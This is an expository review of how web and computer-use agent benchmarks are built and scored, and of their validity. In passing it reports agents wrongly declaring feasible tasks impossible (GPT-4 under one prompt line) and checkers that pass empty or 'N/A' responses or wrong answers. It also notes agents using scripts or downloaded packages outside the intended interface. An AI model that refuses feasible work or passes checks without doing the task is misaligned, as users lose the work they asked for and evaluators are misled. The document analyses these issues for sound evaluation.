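# Benchmarks for language-model agents in web and app interfaces: design choices and validity

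## Background: how these agents are tested and what validity means

A language-model agent is a language model plus the software that lets it act step by step in an interface. On a website or in an app, the agent receives a view of the current page, chooses an action such as clicking or typing, and then receives a view of the resulting page. Companies now offer these agents for shopping, form-filling and office work. Researchers test them with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for deciding whether each attempt succeeded. The result is usually a success rate, the share of tasks or runs that the rule scores as successful.

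An agent with a 60% success rate on a set of shopping tasks may not be able to handle 60% of the errands a real customer would give it. The tasks may be easier than real errands, the pages tidier than real pages, or the scoring rule wrong about some runs. These are questions of validity, a term from psychological testing. A test is valid to the degree that it measures what its makers say it measures.

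The present format took about nine years to develop. In *World of Bits*, Shi, Karpathy and colleagues (2017) had crowdworkers write web tasks and demonstrate them on real sites, and stored the web traffic so that others could replay it. Their MiniWoB tasks ran on tiny test pages. In *Reinforcement Learning on Web Interfaces Using Workflow-Guided Exploration*, Liu, Guu and colleagues (2018) added longer tasks and shifting layouts under the name MiniWoB++. In *WebShop*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022) simulated a shop with 1.18 million real products and 12,087 written requests, though agents could only search and press buttons. *Mind2Web* (2023) used real websites (137, according to *Synapse* (2023)), but in the form of recordings of people working on them. A month later, in *WebArena*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) released working copies of several kinds of site, on which an agent could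 take any route to the goal. *WorkArena* (2024) moved to ServiceNow, a platform for office workflows, with 33 tasks that its successor *WorkArena++* (2024) describes as trivial for humans. *OSWorld* (2024) tested agents on a whole desktop computer with 369 tasks, and AndroidWorld did the same for phones; *Windows Agent Arena* (2024) credits these two as the first to bring real operating systems into the testing. Most of these tasks took a person a couple of minutes, but by June 2026 *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) had workflows with a median human time of about 1.6 hours. The older sets are still in use. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026) treats WebArena as a central benchmark, and some teams, such as the one behind *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026), now use a corrected release with audited tasks.

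### How a run works

Nearly all of these benchmarks use the same loop, which Zhou and colleagues describe formally. The website's state consists of the contents of its databases, the open tabs and the page on display. The agent receives only an observation of that state. The model produces the next action from the instruction, the current observation and the record of earlier observations and actions. The website carries out the action and moves to a new state, and the agent receives a new observation. The run ends when the agent issues a stop action or reaches a limit. A scoring function then scores the run from its sequence of actions and states.

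The harness connects the model to the website. It consists of the prompts, memory, tools and code that turn the model's output into clicks and keystrokes. *StressWeb* (Bai, Wang et al., 2026) divides each cycle of the agent's interaction with the site into perception, action selection and execution. The division is useful because a run can go wrong at any stage. An agent may overlook the right button, see it but choose another, or click it and get no response from the page.

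An agent can receive a page in several forms. The DOM is the tree of elements from which a browser builds the page, including many that users never see. *Mind2Web* notes that a real page may contain thousands of elements, which made it impractical to feed whole pages to the models of 2023. The accessibility tree is a much shorter text description of the page's contents and controls, originally made for screen readers, which read pages aloud to blind users. It gives each element's role, text and properties, such as whether a user can select it. A screenshot keeps visual information that the text forms tend to lose. Patapati (2026) points out in *Navigation Alone Is Not Enough* that layout and colour can carry meaning that appears nowhere in the page's structure.

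In one of WebArena's shopping tasks, the agent must find out when the user last bought shampoo. Before the run, the tester starts the shop from a stored copy, so its roughly 90,000 products and all its records are the same each time. The browser opens logged in as an invented customer who has placed more than 35 orders over two years. The agent receives the question, the page's address, a list of open tabs and the page's accessibility tree, in which every element has a number. If the tree lists element 1757 as a button with the text "Add to Cart", the agent can press it by writing `click [1757]`.

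The agent needs other buttons to answer the shampoo question. In a successful run, it might start by clicking the account link and then the list of past orders. After each click, the harness sends it the tree of the new page. If the list shows dates and order numbers but no products, the agent has to open the orders one at a time, starting with the newest and returning to the list after each, until it finds one that includes shampoo. It finishes with a stop action that contains the date of that order.

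The checker, the program that decides whether a run succeeded, then compares the agent's answer with a reference answer. Two people worked out each reference answer separately, and a third settled any disagreement. WebArena may require the answer to match the reference exactly or only to contain it, or it may use a language model to judge whether the two mean the same thing, which helps with dates because people write them in many ways. A match scores one and anything else scores zero. An agent that searched every order but misread the last date therefore gets the same score as an agent that never left the front page, and a lucky guess scores the same as a correct answer found by careful search. For tasks that change something, such as placing an order, the checker inspects the website's records or the resulting page instead of an answer.

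### The parts of a benchmark item

A benchmark item, such as the shampoo task, consists of an instruction, a starting state (the data, accounts and open screens at the start), a format for observations and actions, a step limit, and a rule for success. These parts differ greatly between benchmarks, for example between WebArena and the more recent StressWeb.

| Part of the item | WebArena, Zhou and colleagues | StressWeb, Bai and colleagues |
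|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 812 goals in everyday language, written from 241 templates | 149 requests across 10 websites |
| Starting state | Copies of familiar kinds of site, with a user who has a history there | Purpose-built sites, each in a clean version and six disturbed ones |
| Observation | Address, open tabs, accessibility tree, previous action | Current and recent screenshots, DOM, full history of actions and outcomes |
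| Step limit | 30 | 100 |
| Success rule | Comparison with a reference answer, or a check of the site's state | Scripts that check the page's state at several points along the way |

The same instruction would be a different test under each of the two sets of conditions. WebArena's first experiments also stopped a run after three invalid actions in a row, so a model that often made errors in the command format could fail even if it browsed well.

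For this reason, *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) calls a score the output of a pipeline and "not a direct observation of capability." Dong, Ma and colleagues re-examined 150 recorded failures and found that a number of them had been wrongly scored. The first WebArena results show how the prompt can affect a score. Some WebArena tasks are deliberately impossible. One asks for the shop's contact number, which the site does not provide, and the right response is to say so. The prompt therefore told the agent to answer "N/A" if it believed that a task could not be done. OpenAI's GPT-4 succeeded on 11.70% of all tasks with this instruction and 14.41% after Zhou and colleagues removed it.

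With the sentence in the prompt, GPT-4 wrongly declared 54.9% of the feasible tasks impossible. Removing it raised success on feasible tasks from 8.63% to 13.02% and lowered success on impossible tasks from 77.78% to 44.44%. The overall difference is about 22 of 812 tasks, and the model's output varied between runs, so chance may explain part of it. Chance is a less likely explanation for two large changes in opposite directions. One line of the harness changed the same model's overall score by almost a quarter, so each score measures GPT-4 with a particular prompt rather than its ability to use the web.

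Tools matter in the same way. The system in *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) could click through windows and also run shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system. The main official baselines on the same benchmark typically use only the windows, so differences between the two sets of results can reflect the tools as well as the models.

Scoring conventions can also affect results. Mind2Web compares each predicted action with a person's action in a recorded demonstration. *ScribeAgent* (2024) describes an agent that clicked on a text box before typing in it, where the recording went straight to typing, and that sometimes picked a slightly more deeply nested page element with exactly the same function. The scoring marked such choices of element as errors. An agent's developers have an interest in finding such faults, but readers can follow the mechanism without taking the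 developers' side.

### Construct validity, ecological validity and reliability

Researchers cannot measure the ability to use websites directly, as they can measure height. They have to infer it from things they can observe. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that social scientists call such a quantity a construct. Construct validity is the degree to which a benchmark measures the ability it names. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) relate it to how far a score supports a claim about the phenomenon of interest.

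Their scheme has four parts: a phenomenon, a task that stands in for it, a metric that scores the task, and a claim about the result. In WebArena, the phenomenon is carrying out everyday business on the web, the task is the 812 instructions, and the metric is the success rate. The claim was that the best models of 2023 were "far from perfect performance in these real-life tasks." A flaw in any part, or in how the parts connect, weakens the claim even if every number is correct.

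Many benchmark makers do not examine the links. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences up to 2024. Only 53.4% of the articles presented any evidence of construct validity, and fewer than one in ten benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. The review covers all kinds of language-model tests, from medical exam questions to code, so the percentages may not hold for web and app agents.

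*Measurement Without Validity* (2026) borrows several kinds of evidence for construct validity from psychological testing. Content validity is whether the tasks cover the whole ability or only the part that is easy to score. Criterion validity is whether scores correlate with some outside measure of the same ability. Scores should also correlate with those from related tests and not with those from unrelated ones. WebArena's coverage reflects how its authors use the web. They chose the types of website by going through about 200 examples from their own browser histories, and because they are computer scientists, one of the four main types is a platform for software development. Banks, medical appointments and government forms are absent. Their absence is not a defect in a test of the four types, but it limits what a WebArena score can show about web use in general.

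Ecological validity is the degree to which tasks and settings resemble those in which people actually use agents. Bean and colleagues treat it as one aspect of construct validity, alongside whether a score predicts later performance. A benchmark can nevertheless have high construct validity for a narrow ability and low ecological validity. For example, it might measure very well how an agent searches one shop's order history, but have little in common with the work that any buyer of the agent has in mind. Bai and colleagues grant that full working websites brought web benchmarks closer to real conditions, but object that most tests still use unusually stable pages, without the late responses, failed updates, pop-ups and moving layouts of the ordinary web. *The Illusion of Evaluation* (2026) argues that the tasks, simulated users, permissions and success criteria of a benchmark like WebArena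 may not match those of a given company's product, so the company needs evidence that the benchmark is relevant to it.

Validity also differs from reliability, which is the consistency of a measurement under the same conditions. A bathroom scale that reads three kilograms too high every morning is reliable but inaccurate. Automatic checkers are prone to the same fault. If a website renames a button, a checker that looks for the old name will reject every correct run, however many times the test is repeated. Low reliability is also a problem. If an agent's result depends on which advertisement happens to cover the page that day, the random variation will hide much of the difference between a good agent and a poor one.

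Agreement between evaluators does not show that they are right, because two language models that read the same run may miss the same errors. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) adds that the quality of a piece of work has distinct components, including whether the agent handled the task and whether it followed its rules. A checker may track one of these closely and miss the other, in which case its consistency is weak evidence that it measures the "success" reported in the headline figure.

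### Two conditions for a sound verdict

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives the most practical statement of what validity requires of agent benchmarks. Its 43-item Agentic Benchmark Checklist rests on two conditions.

- **Task validity:** an agent can solve the task if, and only if, it has the ability that the task is meant to test.
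- **Outcome validity:** the verdict is positive if, and only if, the agent did the task.

Together, the two conditions link an agent's ability to its success on a task, and that success to the benchmark's verdict. If both hold, a positive verdict proves that the agent has the ability. Each "if and only if" can fail in either direction.

Suppose a task is meant to test whether an agent can compare products, and it asks, "Which is cheaper, the red kettle or the blue one?" An agent that always answers "red" without opening either page will be right about half the time, so it can succeed without the ability. If the page for the blue kettle fails to load, even an agent that compares products very well cannot find the answer, so the ability is no longer enough for success. Task validity fails in both cases, no matter how good the checker is.

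A shopping task can illustrate outcome validity. The instruction is "Order two blue kettles to my home address", and the checker passes any run whose newest order contains a blue kettle. An agent that orders only one kettle passes. This is a false positive, a failed run scored as a success. If the programmers then require the address to match the reference letter for letter, an agent that orders both kettles to "12 Mill St." may fail because the reference is "12 Mill Street". This is a false negative, a correct run scored as a failure.

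Real benchmarks have had equally clear failures. In τ-bench, where agents handle customer-service requests, some airline customers ask for things the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the agent passes if it leaves the booking database unchanged. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that returned empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent built on GPT-4o. On outcome validity, *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, the checklist team's plain-language summary, describes a WebArena task about the length of a journey. The correct answer was 63 minutes, but the language model that graded the task accepted the agent's answer of "45 + 8 minutes". Of the ten benchmarks the team assessed, seven violated task validity and seven violated outcome validity.

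The success rates that Zhou and colleagues published imply that about 36 of WebArena's 812 tasks are deliberately impossible. An agent that answered "N/A" to every task without looking at a page would therefore score about 4.4%. Google's text-bison-001 model scored 5.05% in the same experiments, and a score that low is hardly evidence of any ability to browse.

No real benchmark can meet the two conditions exactly. An agent may succeed at a task on one run and fail on the next, so having an ability is a matter of degree. Realistic tasks also require more than one ability. The shampoo question, for example, requires navigating, reading dates and knowing when to stop. The conditions are more useful for finding where a fault lies, since a badly built task and a bad checker need different repairs. They don't cover ecological validity, so a benchmark could meet both and still consist of tasks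 that people don't do in real life. The task deserves attention before the checker, because if no agent could complete the task, even a perfect checker would record only failures.

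## Defining the task: instruction, starting state and solvability

A well-defined task has an instruction that determines which outcomes count as success. Many outcomes can qualify, as long as a competent reader could tell them from failures. The agent must be able to reach at least one successful outcome from the starting state, and the starting state must not already count as success. The task also needs a stated step limit, since an agent that takes 60 steps to find a hotel succeeds under a limit of 100 but fails under a limit of 50.

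Step limits can greatly change a score. *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025), a report by XLANG Lab, the University of Hong Kong group that maintains OSWorld, gives success rates for OpenAI's o3 model from 9.1% to 23.0%, depending on the step limit.

The starting state is harder to control, because agents change files, accounts and settings as they work. *Surfer 2* (2025) reports that changes left on WebArena's sites by one run can affect the results of later tasks. *OS-Omni* (2026), a benchmark of long workflows across several platforms, therefore restores each machine to a baseline before a run, adds the task's data, and then arranges the applications that the agent will see. Timing can still disrupt the setup. One OSWorld task is to paste a screenshot at the user's cursor, which a setup script positioned by pressing the down key eight times. If the word processor had not finished loading,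 the cursor landed in the wrong place, and the agent began a different task from the one the checker would score. *STAGE-Claw* (2026) guards against such errors by building every starting state twice and comparing the resulting files, calendars, notes and email.

### Four faults

A task is ambiguous if its instruction has more than one reasonable reading and the checker accepts only some of them. One OSWorld task is to align the first text box on a slide to the right. Epoch AI, a research group that reviewed the whole benchmark, points out that an agent could move the text within the box or move the box itself. On two of the slides, the boxes also belong to a group, so "the first textbox" could mean the group or only its top box. The intended answer is to align the text in the top box, and an agent that moves the box to the right instead scores zero. One of Epoch AI's two reviewers would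 have guessed the intended answer, while the other thought the instruction was fatally ambiguous.

Benchmark makers can repair such a task by narrowing the instruction or by accepting more outcomes. XLANG Lab did both. In a task that involved joining two data files, the instruction didn't specify how to handle the header rows, so the checker now accepts any sensible treatment. In other tasks, the team added exact file names, formats and measurements to the instructions. WebArena Verified, a corrected release of WebArena, also has rewritten instructions. Narrower wording makes scoring easier but makes the instruction less like something a hurried person would write.

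A task is impossible if no agent could reach an acceptable outcome. WebVoyager, a set of 643 tasks on 15 live websites, includes a search for a hotel in Bali from January 1 to 4, 2024. Booking sites don't sell rooms for past nights, so every agent now fails this task. Tasks can also become impossible when a website changes its layout or removes a feature.

If the starting state already meets the request, an agent may pass without doing anything. XLANG Lab describes an instruction to switch off Bluetooth on a machine where Bluetooth was unavailable. An agent might reasonably do nothing or report that the task is impossible, but if the checker tests only whether Bluetooth is off, an agent that crashes at the first step also passes. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026), which uses language models to write customer-service tasks, checks for this fault by requiring that the requested action be permitted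 in the starting state and change something.

Finally, an agent may be able to solve a task without the ability that the benchmark is meant to measure. One WebVoyager task is to find the current world record for the men's 100 metres. Most language models can answer from memory, so a correct answer is weak evidence that the agent can use a website.

Ambiguous and impossible tasks lower scores, while the other two faults raise them, so a benchmark with many of both kinds could still produce a believable average. Zhu and colleagues recommend checking each task individually. A solver program that carries out a known solution can prove that a task is possible as released. Odd results in trial runs can also point to faults. If strong agents keep failing an easy task, it may be impossible, and if agents succeed only on the hard tasks, there may be a shortcut.

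### The audit of WebVoyager

For *Emergence WebVoyager*, Akkil, Allaham and colleagues (2026) had two people examine each of WebVoyager's 643 tasks. More than 75 tasks contained fixed dates. About 15% had answers that a model probably knew already or could find with one search. Many tasks did not specify a website, so an agent that got stuck on one site could move to another or to a search engine. The team revised the tasks to make them more precise.

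| Original task | Problem | Revision |
|---|---|---|
| Book a well-rated hotel near the Louvre for a weekend in March 2024 | "Book" might mean reserve or only find, and the dates have passed | Find a hotel on Booking.com for dates that a script fills in |
| Find a highly rated vegetarian lasagna recipe with zucchini | No required website | The same request, on Allrecipes |
| Find locksmiths in Texas City that are open now | The answer depends on the hour and the time zone | Find locksmiths that are open at 10 a.m. |
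| Find the men's 100 metres record | A model can answer from memory | Removed |

Research teams had also run the original tasks in different ways. Some moved the old dates forward, one of them by eight months, and many did not explain what they had done. The choice of date affects difficulty because an agent may have to click through a calendar month by month. Only three of the 11 published results that Akkil and colleagues compared included the country where the agent ran, although sites show different pages in different countries. Some teams counted a CAPTCHA, a test meant to block automated visitors, as a failure, while others didn't report how they handled it.

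Teams also changed the task list. The developers of the agent Skyvern changed one task from finding a five-star cookie recipe to finding one rated at least 4.5. Browser Use's developers dropped 55 tasks as impossible, though Akkil and colleagues found that many were difficult but possible. Browser Use's published score was 89% on the remaining 588 tasks, or about 523 successes. Counting the dropped tasks as failures would lower the score to 81% of all 643 tasks.

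*Emergence WebVoyager* has 535 tasks and stricter rules. Each task names its website, and an agent that finishes on another site fails. A script sets dates a fixed number of days ahead, so that using the calendar is equally difficult whenever the test takes place. People may step in only to solve a CAPTCHA on a site the task requires. A tester may repeat a run after an outage or a block by the website, but not after a mistake in the agent's reasoning or a bug in its software. Two researchers reviewed each task, and written guidelines set out which answers count.

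Annotators following these guidelines agreed on 95.9% of verdicts. Two people who each passed about two-thirds of runs at random would agree only about 57% of the time, so the guidelines evidently left little room for interpretation. The agreement is weaker evidence that the guidelines are right.

Akkil and colleagues then tested Operator, OpenAI's web agent. It succeeded on 68.6% of tasks, compared with the 87% OpenAI had reported on the original WebVoyager. Its success rate ranged from 100% on Apple's website to 35% on Booking.com.

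The two totals come from different tests. OpenAI had removed an unstated number of tasks, and Akkil and colleagues had replaced easy tasks with harder ones. The changed mix probably explains only part of the gap. If Operator had solved all of the easiest 15% of tasks in the old set, its success rate on the rest would have been about 85%. If it had then failed all of the roughly 10% of tasks in the new set that need deeper reasoning or longer navigation, its total would have been about 76%. The rest of the gap could come from the required websites, stricter scoring, changes to the sites or the tasks that OpenAI left out. Akkil and colleagues work at Emergence AI, which also makes a web agent and so has an interest in how its rivals perform. The study is strong evidence that the published WebVoyager figures are not comparable with one another, but weaker evidence that 87% was wrong for the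 tasks OpenAI used.

### What OSWorld tasks require

OSWorld avoids some of these problems because most of its tasks run on a virtual machine that testers can reset. Epoch AI had one reviewer classify all 361 tasks in common use and another check a random sample. They found the tasks realistic but mostly small, such as adding page numbers to a document. The median task, such as filling the background of an open picture with green, takes six actions. About 12% take more than 20 actions and 5% more than 50. One of the longest, marking a set of multiple-choice exam papers and entering the results in a spreadsheet, takes 104. An agent limited to 100 steps, with one action per step, could not finish it through the interface.

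An agent might use scripts for much of the OSWorld benchmark. Epoch AI estimates that an agent can do about 15% of the tasks entirely in a terminal. In another 30%, terminal commands and short Python programs can replace much of the clicking. For example, a person would use the spreadsheet program to copy values down into blank cells, but an agent can find out which file is open and edit it with a few lines of code. Both methods pass because OSWorld's checkers test only the final state.

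Epoch AI could not say how many OSWorld instructions were ambiguous because its reviewers disagreed about what was acceptable. It reports that "many" were at least moderately ambiguous and that working out the intended meaning was often by far the hardest part of a task. People in the original OSWorld study succeeded on about 72% of tasks, from which Epoch AI infers that ambiguity affects no more than 28%. But that limit applies only to tasks where ambiguity led to failure, because the 72% can include vague tasks whose intended meaning people guessed correctly.

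### Whether a script counts as using a computer

The argument against counting scripted successes is that OSWorld should measure the ability to work through a screen, mouse and keyboard, but agents can do almost half of the tasks with little use of that ability. Success on those tasks would therefore be poor evidence of it. If this is right, OSWorld scores could rise because agents got better at programming, even if they got no better at handling windows and menus.

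The premise about what OSWorld should measure is open to dispute. Terminals are part of computers, and one of the tasks asks for a command that closes a frozen program. Epoch AI considers such tasks appropriate in a test of general computer use, but warns that most readers will picture an agent clicking. The estimate of almost half is also about what agents could do. An agent that could have written a script may have clicked through the menus instead, and one would have to check the trajectory to know which it did. Epoch AI found that agents with tools for running code score considerably higher, and that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes downloaded spreadsheet-editing packages when its harness had no such tool. The argument's last step, that success on a task is poor evidence of an ability the task did not require, seems sound.

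There is good reason to let agents choose their method, since users care mainly about the result. Someone who wants blank cells filled will not mind whether the agent uses a script or the interface, and may prefer the script because it is quicker and makes fewer mistakes. Success by either method supports a claim such as "this agent can do everyday office tasks on an open Linux machine". It doesn't support the same claim about a phone app or a company's booking system, where the agent may have no file to edit and no terminal. The checker may also miss part of the result that matters to the user. For instance, if a script changes a file while it is open in a spreadsheet program, the user may still see the old version.

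Reporting results separately for models without a special channel for running code deals with much of the problem. The official results, as reproduced in Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*, have such a category. In August 2026, Claude Fable 5 scored 86.0% in that category with a limit of 100 steps, while the best result on the full board was 90.2%. Agents in that category may still be able to open a terminal on the screen and type commands, so the score doesn't measure clicking alone.

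### Tasks that an agent should decline or question

About 8% of OSWorld's tasks, and some of WebArena's, are deliberately impossible, usually because a program lacks the requested feature. People do ask for things that software cannot do, and an agent that keeps trying may do damage. Such a task can still be well defined if the checker requires a clear statement that the request is impossible. Zhu and colleagues found that the language model that grades WebArena's impossible tasks also accepted an empty reply, a defect that allowed an agent to pass without doing anything.

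Benchmark makers can also be wrong about which tasks are impossible. OSWorld marked a change to the background of the code editor VS Code as infeasible because the built-in options did not allow it, but agents did it with an extension. Other agents combined several programs where the benchmark's designers had considered only one. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) describes a more systematic method, which runs several agents on a solvable task, finds the tools that every successful run used, and removes them. This is better than relying on one person's judgement, but the task may still be solvable by a route that none of the agents tried.

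A fair test of whether an agent stops when a task is impossible needs possible and impossible versions of the same task, so that an agent cannot do well by always refusing or always acting. Huang, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *Do GUI Agents Know When Not to Act?*, built such pairs from recorded phone screens. Language models rewrote each instruction to contain one conflict, which made stopping the right response, and people checked the results. Some instructions contradicted themselves, such as a request to click the delete button in order to save a file. Others conflicted with the screen, such as a request to press a red button when every button was blue.

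OpenAI's GPT-5 chose the correct action for 76.2% of the ordinary instructions, but stopped for only 4.4% of the self-contradictory ones and 1.1% of those that conflicted with the screen. When the prompt told it to check feasibility first, it stopped for 50.6% and 48.4% of them, and its success on ordinary instructions stayed at 76.2%. In WebArena's first experiments, a sentence about impossible tasks made GPT-4 give up on more than half of the feasible ones. Newer models may handle the warning better, but the tests also differ, since Huang and colleagues scored one action on one screen. Their scoring rule is also debatable. If someone asks an agent to save a file but names the wrong button, the rule counts finding the right one as an error, though many people would want the agent to do that.

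Some tasks require the agent to ask the user for missing information. *MobileWorld* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) omits necessary information from 22.4% of its 201 phone tasks. In one, the user wants to email Kevin, whose address is nowhere on the phone. The agent can ask for the address, and a language model playing the user will provide it. Most of the models tested without a separate planning system succeeded on fewer than 10% of the tasks with missing information.

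The harness has to let the agent ask the user questions. In *AmbiBench* (2026), the phone agent AutoGLM succeeded on 65.2% of tasks with detailed instructions and on none with ambiguous ones. It had no way to ask the user for clarification, so its failure on the ambiguous tasks may be due more to the harness than to how well the model understood what was missing.

Agents can also ask unnecessary questions. *iPrefBench* (2026) separates details that an agent could work out from the user's history from those that only the user knows, and finds that between 60% and 77% of agents' questions were necessary. Agents can make the opposite mistake too, guessing when they should ask, and still succeed if the guess happens to be right. For *EgoUseBench* (2026), reviewers checked whether agents had enough information when they chose an item in 78 successful runs on ambiguous web requests. Checking only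 the chosen item cannot distinguish an informed choice from a lucky guess.

### Where tasks come from

Many benchmarks generate tasks from templates. *AppWorld-UL* (2026) gives the example of a template for ordering a shirt, with blanks for colour and size. It then alters solvable tasks so that the agent should stop or ask, for instance by giving the user two notes with "workout" in their titles. Templates produce many tasks with little effort, but a fault in a template appears in every task made from it, and some combinations of values may not exist in the shop's data. *Surfer 2* corrected 71 WebArena tasks with wrong labels, and its corrections included fixing spelling errors in templates and in the values that fill them.

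OSWorld combines original tasks with tasks taken from forums and tutorials. Forum questions reflect real needs, but the people who wrote them expected a human reader who could reply. In one OSWorld task, a user complains that Chrome on a Surface Pro always opens an unwanted website, and asks what to do. The user is literally asking for advice, but an agent that gave good advice without changing the settings would fail.

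Language models can now write tasks in bulk, so developers have automated the checks that each task is solvable. *OSWorld 2.0* still uses people for part of the checking. Two annotators complete every task in full, and the developers then run several leading agents on it to find solutions its author did not expect. They revise tasks that cause disagreement and remove any that remain impossible or ambiguous.

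Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* that experts are the people least likely to state their assumptions when they write tasks, because they take the necessary context for granted. Epoch AI noticed something similar among its reviewers, who found an instruction less ambiguous the better they knew the conventions for slides or code. An expert who rereads a task may therefore fill in a missing detail without noticing.

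Wang and colleagues built Auto Benchmark Audit to look for such gaps. An agent based on Claude Opus 4.7 reads a task's instruction, files, reference solution and tests, and must cite a file for every problem it reports. It counts a task as faulty if it predicts that most of five competent developers, given only the instruction, would produce solutions that the tests reject. Difficulty alone is not a fault, nor is vague wording that any specialist would read the same way. A fault is minor if a competent developer could work out the intended approach with some effort, and major if no amount of expertise would make up for the missing information or if the tests check the wrong thing.

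The tool found major faults in 25.7% of 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks of many kinds. The share was 41.5% in medicine and 38.4% in professional work, compared with 13.2% in mathematics. This fits the argument about experts and unstated assumptions, but medical and professional tasks also tend to have more complicated scoring, which could explain the difference on its own.

The tool reported major faults in 60 of the 369 tasks in OSWorld's corrected release and minor faults in another 75. The tasks had gone through four rounds of checks, taking over 400 hours, before the first release, and XLANG Lab later worked through about 300 reported problems. Some of the tool's reports are wrong. Human reviewers fully confirmed 73% of 56 major findings from 12 benchmarks. If the same rate held for OSWorld, about 44 tasks, or 12%, would have major faults, close to Epoch AI's estimate that about 10%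 have serious errors. The tool also misses faults. Even with recordings of agents' runs, it found 14 of 21 problems that the maintainers of a programming benchmark had fixed independently.

Dong and colleagues used a different method and got a lower figure. They examined 57 recorded OSWorld failures and found that two were due to broken tasks and eight to checkers that rejected correct work. The totals from Epoch AI and from Wang and colleagues include both kinds of fault, as well as checkers that are too lenient, so they should be higher than a count of broken tasks alone.

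## What the agent sees and what it can do

The same well-defined task can be a different test for two agents if one receives a picture of the page and the other a text description, or if one has to click while the other can run a program. Suppose, for example, that a courier's website has a form asking for the weight of a parcel. The form has a text box labelled "Total weight (kg)", with a red border because the customer has left it empty. Next to it is a button with only a picture of a printer on it. The button that places the booking is below the bottom edge of the window, and the page also contains a hidden field with the customer's account number.

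### One form in four formats

A screenshot shows the layout, the red border and the printer icon, as a person would see them. It doesn't show the hidden field, and the agent has to scroll to find the booking button. The agent must also work out which part of the picture is a text box and where to click.

An extract from the DOM might look like this:

```
<input type="hidden" name="account" value="4417">
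<label for="w">Total weight (kg)</label>
<input id="w" class="error" required>
<button class="icon-print"></button>
<button type="submit">Book courier</button>
```

The extract includes the hidden field and the booking button. The red border appears only as the word `error`, which refers to a style in another file. The extract doesn't show where the controls are on the page, but an agent can at least guess from `icon-print` what the unlabelled button does.

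The accessibility tree is shorter:

```
[12] textbox 'Total weight (kg)', required
[13] button ''
[14] button 'Book courier'
```

Each element now has a number that the agent can use in a command. The hidden field and the red border are gone, and the printer button has no name, so an agent with only the tree cannot tell what that button does. Harnesses also build the tree in different ways. BrowserGym, a common framework for testing web agents, removes wrapper elements that have no properties of their own. *Region4Web* (2026) points out that this can turn groups of related items into one flat list. *Thinking vs. Doing* (2025) prints two trees of the same shop-administration page. The fuller one includes a link without a name and shows that one button opens a menu, while the simpler one leaves out both.

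The fourth format, called Set-of-Mark, is a screenshot on which the harness has drawn a numbered box around each control. The agent sees the red border and the printer icon, and it can choose a number instead of estimating a position. The booking button is still out of view. *OS-Omni* warns that the marks can clutter the picture or draw the agent towards controls unrelated to the task.

Models process text in small units called tokens, and developers usually pay by the token. The form above would take fewer than 100 tokens in either text format, but real pages are far longer. In *Building Browser Agents* (2025), a single weight field takes up more than 100 lines of HTML (the written form of the DOM) but only a few lines of the accessibility tree. On the office platform ServiceNow, *Read More, Think More* (Enomoto, Obara and colleagues, 2026) measured an average of 6,720 tokens per step with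 the tree and 56,653 with HTML. Adding a screenshot to the tree added only about 700 tokens, for a total of 7,446. Full HTML may not fit within a model's input limit. *Beyond Pixels* (2025) reports that 42% of its raw page snapshots exceeded the 128,000 tokens that GPT-4o could accept.

### Five ways to act

The agent's possible actions can differ as much as its observations. In this example, it has to enter a weight of 3.5 kg and place the booking.

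| Action format | What the agent does | What it has to get right |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel coordinates | Clicks at (412, 305), types "3.5", scrolls, clicks at (530, 610) | The position of each control |
| Element handles | `fill('12', '3.5')`, then `click('14')` | Which listed element to use |
| Batched actions | Sends several actions in one step | How the page will change in between |
| Terminal or code | Runs a script that submits the form | How the form works, and the programming |
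| Direct call | `book_courier(weight_kg=3.5)` | Which function to use, and its inputs |

Batching actions saves time, but the agent can't see how the page changes between them. If typing the weight opens a pop-up, the next click in the batch may land on the pop-up. A direct call avoids the form, but only works if the site offers an interface for programs.

These formats therefore test different abilities. An agent that knows what to do may still click a few pixels outside the text box, an error it could not make with an element handle. If an agent using coordinates and one using handles have the same success rate, the first has probably shown more skill at reading a screen. *OS-Omni* uses numbered marks to separate the ability to find a control from the ability to plan the task. A model that fails with a plain screenshot but succeeds with marks probably had trouble finding the control.

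### Tasks that need a particular view

Miyai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *WebChoreArena*, sorted 532 tedious tasks on WebArena's simulated sites by the type of observation each requires. They judged that agents could solve 451 with any type, while 69 need the accessibility tree and 12 need a screenshot. One task needs the tree because a product's rating looks like four stars out of five, or 80 out of 100, but is 78 in the text behind the stars. Another needs a screenshot because the ratings are star icons that don't appear in the tree.

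By these counts, an agent that received only screenshots could not score above 87%, however capable its model was. An agent with only the tree could reach about 98%. Miyai and colleagues avoid this problem by providing the tree for every task and adding a screenshot for the 12 that need one. This is fair to the models, but the 69 tasks still require information that customers can't see. A customer looking at the page sees four stars, not 78, so a task that requires the exact figure tests access to the page's underlying text.

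Tasks that are "solvable with any format" may still be easier in some formats than in others. To measure that difference, researchers have to give the same model observations in different formats.

### The same model with different observations

*OSWorld* (2024) tested text-only models and models that accept images, and tried numbered marks to help them locate controls. The best model succeeded on 12.24% of tasks. Finding the right place on the screen was one of the main difficulties, so formats that already numbered the elements were attractive. Screenshots have since become the norm. In Yutori's August 2026 copy of the OSWorld-Verified leaderboard, only two of the results above 35% used an accessibility tree, and both came from the same small model.

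Strong models can still gain from seeing the structure of a page. Enomoto and colleagues tested this on 330 WorkArena tasks, such as filling in forms and sorting lists. Agents always acted through element handles and had at most 15 steps.

| Model | Accessibility tree | HTML | Tree and screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, high reasoning effort | 55.8% | 73.3% | 59.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.4% | 67.0% | 53.6% |
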